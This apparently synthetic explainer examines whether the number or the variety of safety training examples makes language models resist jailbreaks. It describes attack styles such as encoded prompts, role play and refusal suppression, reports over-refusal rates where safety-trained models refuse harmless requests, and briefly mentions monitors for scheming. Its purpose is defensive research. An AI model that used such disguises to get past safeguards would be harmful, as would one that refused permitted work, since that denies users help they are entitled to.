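# Diversity versus Quantity of Safety Training Examples as the Source of Jailbreak Robustness

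## What do diversity and quantity mean in safety training?

Safety training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests or answer them safely. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus and acquires most of its knowledge, some of which can be misused. Training on a larger set of safety examples usually makes a model harder to jailbreak, which means using a prompt designed to get content the model would otherwise refuse to give. But larger sets also tend to be more varied, with more kinds of harm, more languages and more ways of disguising a request, so the extra protection could come from the number of examples or from their range. The difference matters to developers because language models can now write thousands more examples of a familiar kind cheaply, whereas finding the kinds that a set lacks takes deliberate search.

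### How a safety example works

The simplest safety example pairs a harmful prompt with a safe answer. Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *TRIDENT*, had a second language model write the answers, with instructions to point out what was harmful in the request, refer to a relevant ethical or legal principle and offer constructive guidance. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to imitate such answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the quantity that training minimizes:

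$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here x is the prompt, y_t is the answer's t-th token, and π_θ is the probability that the model, with parameters θ, assigns to that token given the prompt and the earlier tokens. The dataset D mixes safety pairs with ordinary questions and answers. The formula has no term for harm, so the model learns which prompts to refuse only from the examples. If every harmful prompt in D is a single plain question in English, the examples don't determine whether the model should also refuse a harmful request contained in a long story in Hausa.

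A preference example adds a worse answer to the same prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses these triplets of prompt x, preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, and minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where π_ref is the model before this training, σ is the logistic function and β sets how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, took the rejected answers from the very model they meant to repair, keeping the prompts on which it had actually failed, and borrowed the safe answers from two other models.

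In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers instead of copying supplied ones. Something scores these answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scorer may be a reward model trained on preference pairs, or a language model acting as judge. The AI company Reflection describes a language model judge in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). On a harmful prompt, an answer passes if it refuses or steers elsewhere, and on a harmless prompt it passes only if it answers the request. For a disguised request, the judge is also given the plain request behind the disguise. Reflection used five harmful prompts for every harmless one, and dropped the prompts that the model already handled reliably after SFT.

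The harmless prompts are included to counter over-refusal, a common side effect of safety training in which a model refuses harmless requests. In Beam's RL stage, refusal of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms while compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. A later training stage partly reversed the rise and largely reversed the fall. Preference pairs can also reduce over-refusal. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes reward-model data in which the rejected answer to a safe prompt is a needless refusal. In the Hausa experiments of *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a model trained with SFT alone wrongly refused 40.5% of benign prompts. Adding DPO reduced this to 11%, and the model still refused every harmful prompt, though its refusals were in poor Hausa.

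The number of examples is hard to define because SFT and RL use examples differently. An SFT pair is a fixed text that the model may see on many passes through the data, while an RL prompt yields a new batch of answers each time it is used. Here, "example count" means the number of safety examples in the training set, including repeats. The number of unique examples treats an example and its copies as one, including near-duplicates that differ only in surface wording.

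### Scoring a jailbreak

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attack as a modified prompt sent in place of a forbidden one to try to get an on-topic answer to the original. Researchers usually measure robustness by the attack success rate, the share of attack prompts that get a harmful answer, so a lower rate is safer. People can label the answers, but a judge model usually does. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues used Llama-Guard-3-8B and checked its labels by hand on 1,000 requests. Its labels matched those of the human raters 77.67% of the time, and the raters agreed with one another 75.48% of the time.

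Judges also differ in how harmful an answer must be to count as a successful attack. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues count any answer labelled unsafe, whereas Wu and colleagues count only answers with the top score on a five-point harm scale. A 5% success rate in one paper is therefore not equivalent to 5% in the other, and comparisons are safest within a single experiment.

Llama Guard can also serve as a guard classifier, a separate model that labels prompts or answers as harmful and blocks them. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a current guard classifier that handles images and many languages. A guard has its own training data, which has its own gaps. A product can be safe because of its guard even if the model behind it is easy to jailbreak.

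An out-of-distribution test uses harms, attack styles, languages or settings that were absent from training. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, for example, trained on topics such as cybercrime and harassment, then tested on illegal weapons, non-violent crimes and health, using attack styles that were not in the training set. If a test is too similar to the training data, a model that has learned to recognize a few familiar prompts can score as well as one that has learned to refuse harmful requests.

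### The space of possible attacks as a grid

The field's standard picture of diversity comes from *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024), which sorted attack prompts by harm category (the subject of the request, such as fraud or self-harm) and attack style (how the request is disguised or framed, such as role play or misspelling). Ten of each made a grid of 100 cells, and an automated search looked for the most effective prompt in every cell. In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) use a 120-cell grid with 12 harm categories and 10 attack styles. Their reason is that an attacking model trained by RL tends to concentrate on the few cells where it scores best, so a defending model trained against it sees only a biased sample of the threats.

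Real requests also vary in language, in persona (the character and background of whoever is asking) and in setting, such as a single question, a long conversation or a task in which the model operates software tools. Crossing the 120 cells with ten languages, ten personas and those three settings would give a grid of 36,000 cells. Twelve well-chosen examples could show every category, style, language, persona and setting at least once, but covering every combination would take 36,000. A set of a few thousand examples can protect most of the grid only if training on one cell carries over to others.

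Coverage is the number of relevant kinds of examples that appear at least once in the training set. Diversity also depends on how evenly the examples are spread across those kinds.

Two training sets of equal size can differ greatly in diversity. For example, a bookshop wants its chat assistant never to give away endings. Requests can concern four kinds of story (novels, plays, films, television series) and come in five styles (asked plainly, as a quiz, as a bet, in verse, with misspellings), in five languages, from five types of customer, and either in a first message or late in a long chat. That makes 4 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 2 = 1,000 combinations, or cells. One employee writes 1,000 requests about 1,000 different novels, all of them plain English questions from an adult in a first message. A colleague writes one request for each cell. Both sets contain 1,000 distinct examples, but the first fills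 only one cell. If a schoolchild asks about a film in Portuguese, as a quiz, twenty messages into a chat, the request differs on every axis from all the examples in the first set.

The first employee could fairly object that 1,000 novels are varied too. They are, but on an axis that this grid doesn't include, and any numerical measure of diversity likewise depends on which axes are chosen. The same issue arises in published datasets. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues combined 2,949 harmful requests with 20 attack styles to produce 61,830 prompts, which increased the count about twentyfold without adding any new harmful requests. Wu and colleagues found that six earlier safety datasets were heavily skewed by subject, with most prompts about violent crime, non-violent crime or sexual content.

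### Two ideas from 2023

The debate grew out of two papers published within a few weeks of each other. One, *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives, in which a prompt can set the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse. The second, which matters more for coverage, is mismatched generalization. Pretraining draws on far broader data than safety training does, so a model acquires abilities in areas where it hasn't been trained to refuse.

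Wei and colleagues tested 30 ways of putting a request, including the unaltered prompt as a control, on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful prompts drawn from the two companies' own safety testing. The unaltered prompts succeeded 3% of the time on GPT-4 and never on Claude. When the same prompts were put into a standard text encoding, they succeeded 34% of the time on GPT-4 and 38% on Claude. The older and weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo was safer in this respect because it mostly failed to understand the encoded requests. On this account, the range of phrasings that safety training must cover grows as models learn to understand more of them, so a safety set that was adequate for one generation has gaps in the next.

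The most telling case was Claude v1.3, which evidence suggested Anthropic had trained against harmful role play. Every role-play attack on it failed, and it even refused a harmless role-play request. Yet for each of the 32 prompts, at least one other attack worked. This fits the coverage view well, but the evidence is indirect because Wei and colleagues could not see either company's training data. Wider coverage also may not resolve competing objectives. Both models have long been superseded, but *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the coverage idea by sorting failures according to the domains of language that a model's training covered.

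*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) examined the question for general helpfulness. They trained a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples, 750 from online forums and how-to pages and 250 written or selected by hand for variety. Human raters judged its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases, and preferred them overall to those of a similar model trained on 52,000 examples. *LIMA* explains this result by the superficial alignment hypothesis, under which a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and later training only teaches it which style and format to use, so a small set of examples can be enough.

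Zhou and colleagues then varied the training data on a smaller model. With 2,000 examples each, varied questions from the forum network Stack Exchange gave better results than uniform how-to questions from wikiHow. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality raised the score by half a point on a six-point scale, while increasing the amount of data up to sixteenfold did not improve it. The comparison of variety is the weakest of the three because, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, the two websites differ in more than the variety of their questions.

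*LIMA* has long influenced safety research, though only 13 of its 1,000 training examples dealt with harmful requests. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and Zhou and colleagues warned that an adversarial prompt could often draw a weak response. Helpfulness is averaged over ordinary requests, whereas an attacker looks for the kind of request the model handles worst, and a training set that does well on average may have no examples of that kind.

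Later work has also narrowed the original claim. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared training on 1,000 *LIMA* examples with training on 1,000 task-specific examples, and the task-specific examples led to clearly better accuracy. A judge model still preferred the *LIMA*-style answers in mathematics, though many were wrong, which suggests that preference ratings had rewarded style. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives the idea more support. It found that a few kilobytes of added information can be enough to get strong performance from a pretrained model on mathematics, translation and instruction following, but this result does not cover refusal.

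### Four hypotheses

These starting points lead to four explanations of what makes a safety training set effective. Their predictions differ when an experimenter changes one property of the set and holds the others fixed.

| What does the work | More examples of kinds already covered | Same count spread over more kinds | Same prompts, better answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Attack success rate keeps falling | Little change | Little change |
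| Coverage | Little change after the first few of each kind | Falls, mostly on the kinds added | Little change |
| Both, in different ranges | Falls, then levels off | Helps once each kind has enough examples | Little change |
| Something else, such as answer quality | Little change | Little change | Falls |

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues concluded that volume mattered more than variety, while Wu and colleagues, who held every training set to 3,000 examples, credited variety. *GuardNet* (2026), which describes a guard classifier, assumes the coverage hypothesis without testing it. It caps how much any one source may contribute and sets minimum quotas for important types of attack. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested the hypothesis on guard models and found that more diverse training data reliably helped them detect scheming,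 but had little effect or did some harm on other out-of-distribution tests.

The mixed account is the least simple and perhaps the easiest to believe. On this account, if there are three examples of each kind, a few more might help a good deal, but if there are three hundred, only a new kind would help. The account is hard to refute unless someone predicts beforehand at what point more examples of the same kind should stop helping.

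The case for answer quality starts from how similar refusals are to one another. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) compared training models to give one fixed refusal to every harmful prompt with training them on a fixed but unrelated text. The models learned both within about 100 steps and also produced both on new harmful prompts, which suggests that the refusal depended little on the prompt's content. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) concludes that more varied prompts may achieve little while the answers stay so repetitive. Neither finding directly measures jailbreak robustness.

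Factors other than the examples may also matter, such as the staging of training and the size of the model. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that DPO in planned stages cut the attack success rate by 16.5 percentage points compared with standard DPO. The *Beam Model Technical Report* records that, with data and recipe fixed, going from 100 to 501 billion parameters nearly halved over-refusal but slightly weakened refusal of harmful requests.

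*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that swapping the SFT safety data had a larger effect on which jailbreak prompts succeeded than rerunning the same training. Almost all of that difference came from one collection of test prompts, WildJailbreak. The experiment also tried only one alternative safety set, so it cannot show whether the number of examples, their coverage or their answers made the difference.

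## How is the diversity of a safety dataset measured?

An experiment that compares a varied safety set with a uniform one needs a numerical measure of how varied each is. Researchers have dozens of candidate measures, which can rank the same datasets in different orders. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) separates three properties that a measure might capture, using a scheme that draws on ecology and economics. Variety is close to coverage, and balance is the evenness across kinds that separates diversity from coverage. Disparity is how much the kinds differ from one another. Five kinds of fraud and five unrelated harms can have the same variety and balance, but the unrelated harms are more disparate.

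### Counting words

The simplest measures use only vocabulary. The type-token ratio is the number of distinct words in a text divided by the total number of words. It falls as a text gets longer, because common words recur, so a large dataset scores lower than a small one in the same style. *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (Yang, Nan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by computing the ratio on 30 tokens from each example and averaging the results. But this version doesn't compare examples with each other, so a set made of one example copied 10,000 times scored 0.887, higher than the 0.870 scored by 10,000 random examples.

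Self-BLEU does compare examples. BLEU, a score first used for machine translation, measures how many of a text's word sequences also occur in some reference texts. Self-BLEU takes the rest of the dataset as the reference:

$$\text{Self-BLEU}(X) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{BLEU}\left(x_i,\; X\setminus\{x_i\}\right)$$

A high score means repetitive wording. Suppose two customers of the bookshop write "Tell me how the novel ends" and "Tell me how the film ends". Five of the six words in the first request also occur in the second, but only three of its five two-word sequences and two of its four three-word sequences do. The score therefore depends on sequence length. *Be a Multitude to Itself* (2025) averages over sequences of one to five words, whereas *PersonaTeaming* (2026) uses single words only, so their scores are not comparable. At any length, a thorough paraphrase of a request looks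 new even though its meaning is the same.

### Counting kinds of harm

Category measures first assign each prompt to a harm category. If p_k is the share of prompts in category k, the entropy of the set is

$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \ln p_k$$

Entropy, H, is zero when all prompts are in the same category and reaches its maximum, ln K, when they are split evenly among K categories. Its exponential, e^H, is the effective number of categories, which is the number of equally full categories that would have the same entropy.

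A dataset of 1,000 prompts in ten categories might have 910 about fraud and 10 in each of the others. The fraud category contributes −0.91 ln 0.91, or about 0.086, to the entropy, and each small category contributes −0.01 ln 0.01, or about 0.046. The total is about 0.50, and its exponential gives 1.65 effective categories. An even split has an entropy of 2.30 and gives 10 effective categories, but both sets cover all ten. If a model needs only a few examples of each kind, the two sets should protect it about equally well, and the effective number would make the uneven set look far worse than it is.

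Test sets tend to be more even than this. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) reports that HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has between 22 and 100 prompts in each of its seven categories. These counts give about 6.3 effective categories. *AILuminate* (2025) describes a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that has 12,000 prompts, with 1,000 for every hazard category, so it has exactly 12 effective categories.

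Researchers choose how many categories to use. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (2025) found six groups by clustering prompts from several benchmarks. Wu and colleagues started from the 14 hazard categories of Llama Guard, then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to divide them into 100 and GPT-4o-mini to sort the prompts. Some of the 100 categories overlap. A request for a rival firm's secrets could go under "Theft of Trade Secrets" or "Workplace Information Leakage", and the entropy depends on which one GPT-4o-mini assigns.

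Labelling errors can also make a skewed set look more balanced than it is. If a model mislabelled a tenth of the 910 fraud prompts and spread them evenly across the other nine categories, the effective number would rise from 1.65 to about 2.4 even though the prompts were the same.

### Measuring distance

Other measures need no categories. They use embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists, which makes each prompt a point in space. To compute cluster inertia, an algorithm sorts the points into a chosen number of clusters, then adds up the squared distance of each point from the centre of its cluster:

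$$\text{Inertia} = \sum_{k}\sum_{x\in C_k}\lVert e(x)-\mu_k\rVert^2$$

Here e(x) is the embedding of prompt x and μ_k is the centre of cluster C_k. The measure increases when prompts are more spread out, but it also increases with fewer clusters and, unless it is divided by the number of examples, with more examples.

The Vendi score of Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, extends the effective number to degrees of similarity. The user fills an n-by-n matrix with the similarity of every pair of examples, with ones on the diagonal, and divides it by n. The eigenvalues λ_i of the result add up to 1, so they have an entropy, and the score is its exponential:

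$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i}\lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

If similarity is 1 within a category and 0 between categories, the non-zero eigenvalues are the category shares, and the fraud-heavy set again scores 1.65. Measuring similarity helps when categories are partly alike. With ten categories of equal size and a similarity of 0.5 between any two, one eigenvalue is 0.55 and nine are 0.05, so the score is about 5.3 instead of 10.

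Mean pairwise distance is simpler and more common than the Vendi score, but Friedman and Dieng show that it rises less and less as the number of kinds grows. Going from ten equally common and completely dissimilar kinds to twenty raises it only from 0.90 to 0.95, while the Vendi score doubles.

Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding measures by building datasets in which variety, balance or disparity rose in five steps while the other two stayed fixed. No measure responded to just one of the three. On sentences from Wikipedia, graph entropy did best, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 with the true order. Cluster inertia reached 0.85 and the Vendi score 0.77. Mean pairwise distance did so badly that they advise against using it. Some results changed with the embedding model, and a model trained on writing style could not detect differences in topic.

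For safety data, missing a difference between examples is more worrying than exaggerating one. An embedding that mainly reflects topic may place a plain request and its role-play version close together, although they pose different problems for a model. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) warned that examples can be spread out in embedding space without varying in attack style or harm category. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) scored style diversity separately for a similar reason, and acknowledged that the field had no agreed measure.

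### Counting attack tactics

Researchers can also count attack styles directly by having a model label the tactics in each prompt. Wu and colleagues report the share of prompts with each of the ten most common labels, including role play, nested tasks, moral dilemmas and softened wording. One prompt can have several labels, so the shares don't add up to 100% and the entropy formula doesn't apply directly. Adding up the shares gives about 2.8 labels per prompt in WildBreak, a dataset built from jailbreak tactics, and 2.6 in TRIDENT-EDGE, which Wu and colleagues made by rewriting harmful requests with six attack methods. HH-RLHF, which crowdworkers wrote by hand, has 0.9.

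These labels look rather loose. Wu and colleagues say that most earlier datasets neglect jailbreak tactics, yet 44% of the prompts in one of them, Safe-RLHF, are labelled "indirect reference", compared with 30% in WildBreak. Either plain requests are often oblique or the labelling model applies the label too readily. The list also has no label for rare languages or changes of tense, two of the six methods used to build TRIDENT-EDGE.

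Tactics that share components make a raw count too high. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives a correction for attacks in a test, which could serve for training prompts too:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_v w_v\right)^2}{\sum_{u,v} w_u w_v \rho_{uv}}$$

Here w_v is the weight of variant v, and ρ_uv is the number of components that variants u and v share divided by the number found in either, excluding components common to all variants. Ten equally weighted variants with ρ = 0.5 between every pair count as 100/55, or about 1.8 variants.

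### Seven datasets compared

Wu and colleagues applied several measures to six earlier datasets and to TRIDENT-CORE, the version of their dataset without the attack methods. Their intent entropy measures how evenly a dataset covers the 100 harm categories. They must have used base-2 logarithms, because the reported entropy of 6.21 is above 4.61, the maximum for 100 categories with natural logarithms. The effective number of categories is therefore 2 to the power of the entropy.

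| Dataset | Type-token ratio | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | Cluster inertia | Intent entropy | Effective categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AART | 0.09 | 0.13 | 41.17 | 5.19 | 37 |
| AttaQ | 0.08 | 0.08 | 33.70 | 5.08 | 34 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.13 | 0.04 | 32.75 | 5.51 | 46 |
| Safe-RLHF | 0.11 | 0.06 | 36.00 | 5.25 | 38 |
| WildBreak | 0.15 | 0.05 | 49.72 | 5.49 | 45 |
| WildChat | 0.12 | 0.04 | 35.81 | 5.56 | 47 |
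| TRIDENT-CORE | 0.18 | 0.04 | 56.51 | 6.21 | 74 |

TRIDENT-CORE ranks first or joint first in every column, but among the paper's other measures, WildChat beats it on one index of vocabulary and WildBreak narrowly beats it on another. The ranking of the other datasets changes with the measure. HH-RLHF has the lowest inertia of the seven but the third-highest intent entropy and a joint-best Self-BLEU. AART, which a language model generated by combining elements within risk categories, has the most repetitive wording but the third-highest inertia.

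Intent entropy also favored TRIDENT-CORE, because its prompts were developed from the same 14 Llama Guard categories that GPT-4o later divided into the 100 used for scoring. Wu and colleagues checked for this by re-sorting all seven datasets under two schemes from other papers. TRIDENT-CORE was still the most evenly distributed, but the results for the other datasets changed considerably. Under a seven-category scheme, 86% of AART is about violence, which leaves it with only 1.9 effective categories. WildChat, drawn from real conversations with ChatGPT, drops from second place to fourth because over half of its prompts are sexual, and WildBreak rises from fourth to second.

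### Finding near-duplicates

The near-duplicate rate is the share of prompts in a dataset that closely resemble another prompt in it. To measure it, Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, embedded every prompt, computed the cosine similarity of each pair (1 means the embeddings point in the same direction), and counted a prompt as duplicated if its similarity to at least one other prompt reached a set threshold. They applied this to HarmBench and to AdvBench, another widely used set of harmful requests, which has 520 prompts. For comparison, they took random samples of the same sizes from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

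At a similarity threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench entries were near-identical to another entry, and at 0.99 over 11% still were. At 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94% of the matched mathematics problems. In *Exploring Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs through Intent Concealment and Diversion*, Cui, Mao and colleagues (2025) counted 24 AdvBench entries that ask for bomb-making instructions. A model that learns to refuse one of these requests will probably refuse most of the others, so its AdvBench score counts the same success many times.

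The amount of duplication measured in HarmBench depends heavily on the similarity threshold. At 0.85, 16% of its prompts were duplicated, against 3.5% of the mathematics sample. At 0.9, Golchin and Wetter kept one prompt from each group of duplicates, which removed none of HarmBench's 200 prompts but cut AdvBench from 520 to 207. They note that no threshold is generally accepted. The same threshold also means different things for different embedding models, and short commands with the same opening words tend to score as similar even when their requests differ. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports a similar problem in mathematics and coding data, where similarity measures wrongly flagged distinct problems that shared a template.

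Papers also define the rate differently. *TuneAhead* (2026) uses the share of all pairs that reach the threshold, which can be tiny even in a very repetitive set. For example, *FUSE* (2026) compares texts by the eight-character strings they share. Among its 200 harmful queries, only 155 of the 19,900 pairs (0.8%) reached a similarity of 0.50. Yet 38 queries were redundant at the stricter threshold of 0.80, leaving 162 unique examples.

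Comparing prompts in pairs can miss a sentence form shared by thousands of otherwise different prompts. In synthetic safety data, for example, harmless prompts are often questions and harmful ones are often commands. *SEA-Guard* (2026) addressed this by dropping examples that a simple classifier could label confidently from their words alone, which cut the dataset from a million examples per language to 870,000.

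### Does any measure predict robustness?

The most thorough test of whether diversity scores predict a trained model's performance used general instruction data. Yang and colleagues built 53 training sets of 10,000 examples each by applying different selection methods to the same pool, then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on each set. They correlated each diversity score with the models' results on two benchmarks of general helpfulness, and repeated this with 25 sets on Qwen-2.5-7B.

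| Measure | Correlation, Llama | Correlation, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| Vendi score | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Cluster inertia | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Entropy over clusters | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| NovelSum | 0.97 | 0.90 |

NovelSum is their own measure. It adds up each example's distances to all the others, giving more weight to near neighbours and to crowded regions of the pool. Its lead may be partly due to tuning, since changing either of its two weighting exponents lowered the Llama correlation to between 0.55 and 0.91. Extreme cases also contribute to the correlations for all the measures. Of the 53 Llama sets, 24 consisted of between 1 and 5,000 examples copied until they filled the quota, so a measure can do well largely by giving low scores to sets full of copies. Su and colleagues add that a correlation with performance doesn't prove that a measure captures diversity,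 because it may be tracking something else that improves performance.

Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment with attack success rate as the outcome. *TRIDENT* allows a rough check, since Wu and colleagues also trained a model on 3,000 examples from each source. Across the seven sets, higher cluster inertia went with a lower average attack success rate (a rank correlation of about 0.86 between diversity and robustness), while intent entropy had almost no relation to it (about 0.14). This evidence is weak because there are only seven sets, diversity was measured on TRIDENT-CORE but the model was trained on TRIDENT-EDGE, and only HH-RLHF and Safe-RLHF kept their original answers. Those two had the highest attack success rates, so the answers could explain much of the pattern.

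The simplest measure, a count of kinds, has not done well either. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues measured variety by the number of topics and attack styles, and found that it mattered less than volume. *SPARD* (2026) picked safety examples by a combined score for relevance and diversity, to protect a model against harmful fine-tuning data rather than jailbreak prompts. On its own, the choice of examples barely mattered, and attack success mostly stayed above 73%. The score made a clear difference only once a separate constraint on the training updates was in place.

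## Why can a dose curve not tell quantity from coverage?

A dose curve plots robustness against the number of safety examples in the training set. Researchers usually make one by taking random subsets of a single pool, from small to large, training a copy of the model on each and attacking every copy. A larger random subset also contains more kinds of harm and more attack styles, and using it usually means longer training or a larger share of safety data in the mixture. Any of these could make attack success fall steadily as the subsets grow, so the fall doesn't prove that quantity protects the model.

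### Three published curves

An early example comes from Meta's *Llama 2* (2023). Meta trained six models on the same roughly 900,000 helpfulness samples, adding 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety samples. It scored their answers on its own test sets with its own reward models. The mean safety score rose markedly with more safety data, while the mean helpfulness score stayed level. The most unsafe answers gradually disappeared, which matters more than the mean because an attacker needs only one unsafe answer. False refusals became more common, but even with all the safety data they stayed at about 0.05% on ordinary prompts. The rate was much higher on 210 harmless prompts that Meta had designed to look dangerous.

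Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, worked on a smaller scale and tested direct harmful requests, not jailbreaks. They took 2,000 random questions from an Anthropic red-teaming dataset and had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn them into instructions and write safe answers. They then fine-tuned three small models on 20,000 general instructions plus 100 to 2,000 of these safety examples. A reward model rated the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 4. The ratings began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough for a large improvement. With 2,000, the main model refused more than half of 50 harmless prompts from XSTest, a test for over-refusal.

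Those models are long out of date, but the method is still used. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with DPO on ten subsets of a public preference dataset, from 100 pairs to all 63,094. They attacked each version with refusal suppression, which tries to rule out the usual forms of refusal. They repeated the sweep on a filtered subset in which every pair has one explicitly safe and one explicitly unsafe answer.

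| Preference pairs | Attack success rate, whole pool | Attack success rate, filtered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.6% | 33.9% |
| 500 | 33.3% | 28.8% |
| 1,000 | 31.4% | 24.0% |
| 2,000 | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| 5,000 (5,406 filtered) | 25.0% | 0.3% |
| 20,000 | 16.3% | – |
| 63,094 | 9.9% | – |

Some curves are nearly flat. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) found that 25% to 50% of its jailbreak samples usually protected about as well as the full set. A flat curve is no easier to interpret than a falling one, because the smaller subset may already have contained every kind of attack in the pool, or the model may have stopped benefiting from more examples of any kind.

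### How coverage grows with the sample

Suppose that a pool of training examples contains several attack styles and that style i makes up a share p_i of it. One random draw misses style i with probability 1 − p_i, so N independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p_i)^N. The chance that the style appears at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − p_i)^N, and adding this up over the styles gives the expected coverage:

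$$\mathbb{E}[C_N] = \sum_i \left[1-(1-p_i)^N\right]$$

Ecologists use the same formula for the number of species in a sample of animals, and *On species richness and rarefaction* (Shimadzu, 2018) derives it. The formula allows the same example to be drawn twice, which cannot happen in a random subset, but this makes little difference while the subset is a small part of the pool.

Expected coverage rises with N until every style is present, and common styles usually appear before rare ones. Suppose there are ten styles, five with a share of 18% each and five with 2% each. In 20 draws, each common style has a 98% chance of appearing and each rare style has a 33% chance, so the expected coverage is 6.6 styles. In 200 draws, it is 9.9.

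Now suppose the model learns all it can about a style from one example. Attacks succeed 5% of the time in styles it has seen and 60% of the time in styles it hasn't. The average success rate over the ten styles is then 5% plus 55% times the share of styles it hasn't seen. This average falls from about 24% at 20 examples to 5.5% at 200, which makes a convincing dose curve even though further examples of the same style teach the model nothing.

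A model that ignores styles altogether could produce the same curve. From about 20 examples on, the common styles are almost always present, so the average depends almost entirely on the rare ones and is close to

$$A(N) = 5\% + 27.5\% \times 0.98^N$$

This is also the formula for a model in which every further example, of whatever style, removes 2% of the remaining excess over 5%.

| Examples | Expected styles present | Average success if one example per style is enough | Average success if every example helps equally |
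|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.6 | 23.9% | 23.4% |
| 50 | 8.2 | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| 100 | 9.3 | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| 200 | 9.9 | 5.5% | 5.5% |

No amount of precision in measuring the average would separate these two models in practice. More points on the curve wouldn't help either.

The example is a small case of a general result. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, studied a learner that simply memorizes. It answers correctly if it has met the same feature before and otherwise fails. If feature i has frequency θ_i in both training and testing, the expected error after n examples is

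$$\mathbb{E}_n = \sum_i \theta_i(1-\theta_i)^n$$

With a finite number of equally common features, the error falls exponentially as the number of examples n grows. But many real quantities, such as word frequencies, have a few very common members and a long tail of rare ones. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(α+1), the error falls roughly as n^−β, with β = α/(1+α). For α = 1, four times as much data halves the error, and the improvement shows no sign of levelling off. People have such power laws in mind when they say that more data keeps helping, but this learner never benefits from a second example of the same feature.

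In Hutter's deliberately simple model, learning about one feature does not carry over to another, whereas in real language models it does. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes data that follow nested rules, for which the curve can be S-shaped instead, so the shape of a curve is a poor guide to its cause.

The more finely examples are divided into kinds, the more of a real dose curve coverage could explain. Meta's smallest non-zero dose was about 1,000 samples. A harm category with a 1% share would almost certainly appear in a random draw of that size, so covering more broad categories can't explain the improvement at larger doses. But a kind with a share of one in 10,000, such as a particular harm in a particular disguise and language, would be missing from 1,000 random samples about 90% of the time and almost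 never from 100,000. Meta's annotators varied their prompts by risk category and by attack vector, including misspelling, role play and languages other than English, so there were many rare combinations. *Llama 2* describes safety as "inherently a long-tail problem".

A developer can estimate whether adding more random examples to a subset would still bring in new kinds. Shimadzu gives the Good–Turing estimate, which puts the probability that the next example is of a new kind at about s₁/n, where n is the number of examples so far and s₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. In the ten-style case, 20 examples would contain on average about 1.8 styles that appear exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next example has a new style is about 9%, compared with a true chance of 8.4%.

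This estimate covers only the styles in the pool. If a style has p_i = 0, no random subset will contain it, and its term in the coverage formula is zero at every N. The ten-style curve would level off at 5% even if an eleventh style, absent from both the pool and the test, still succeeded 60% of the time.

### What else changes along the curve

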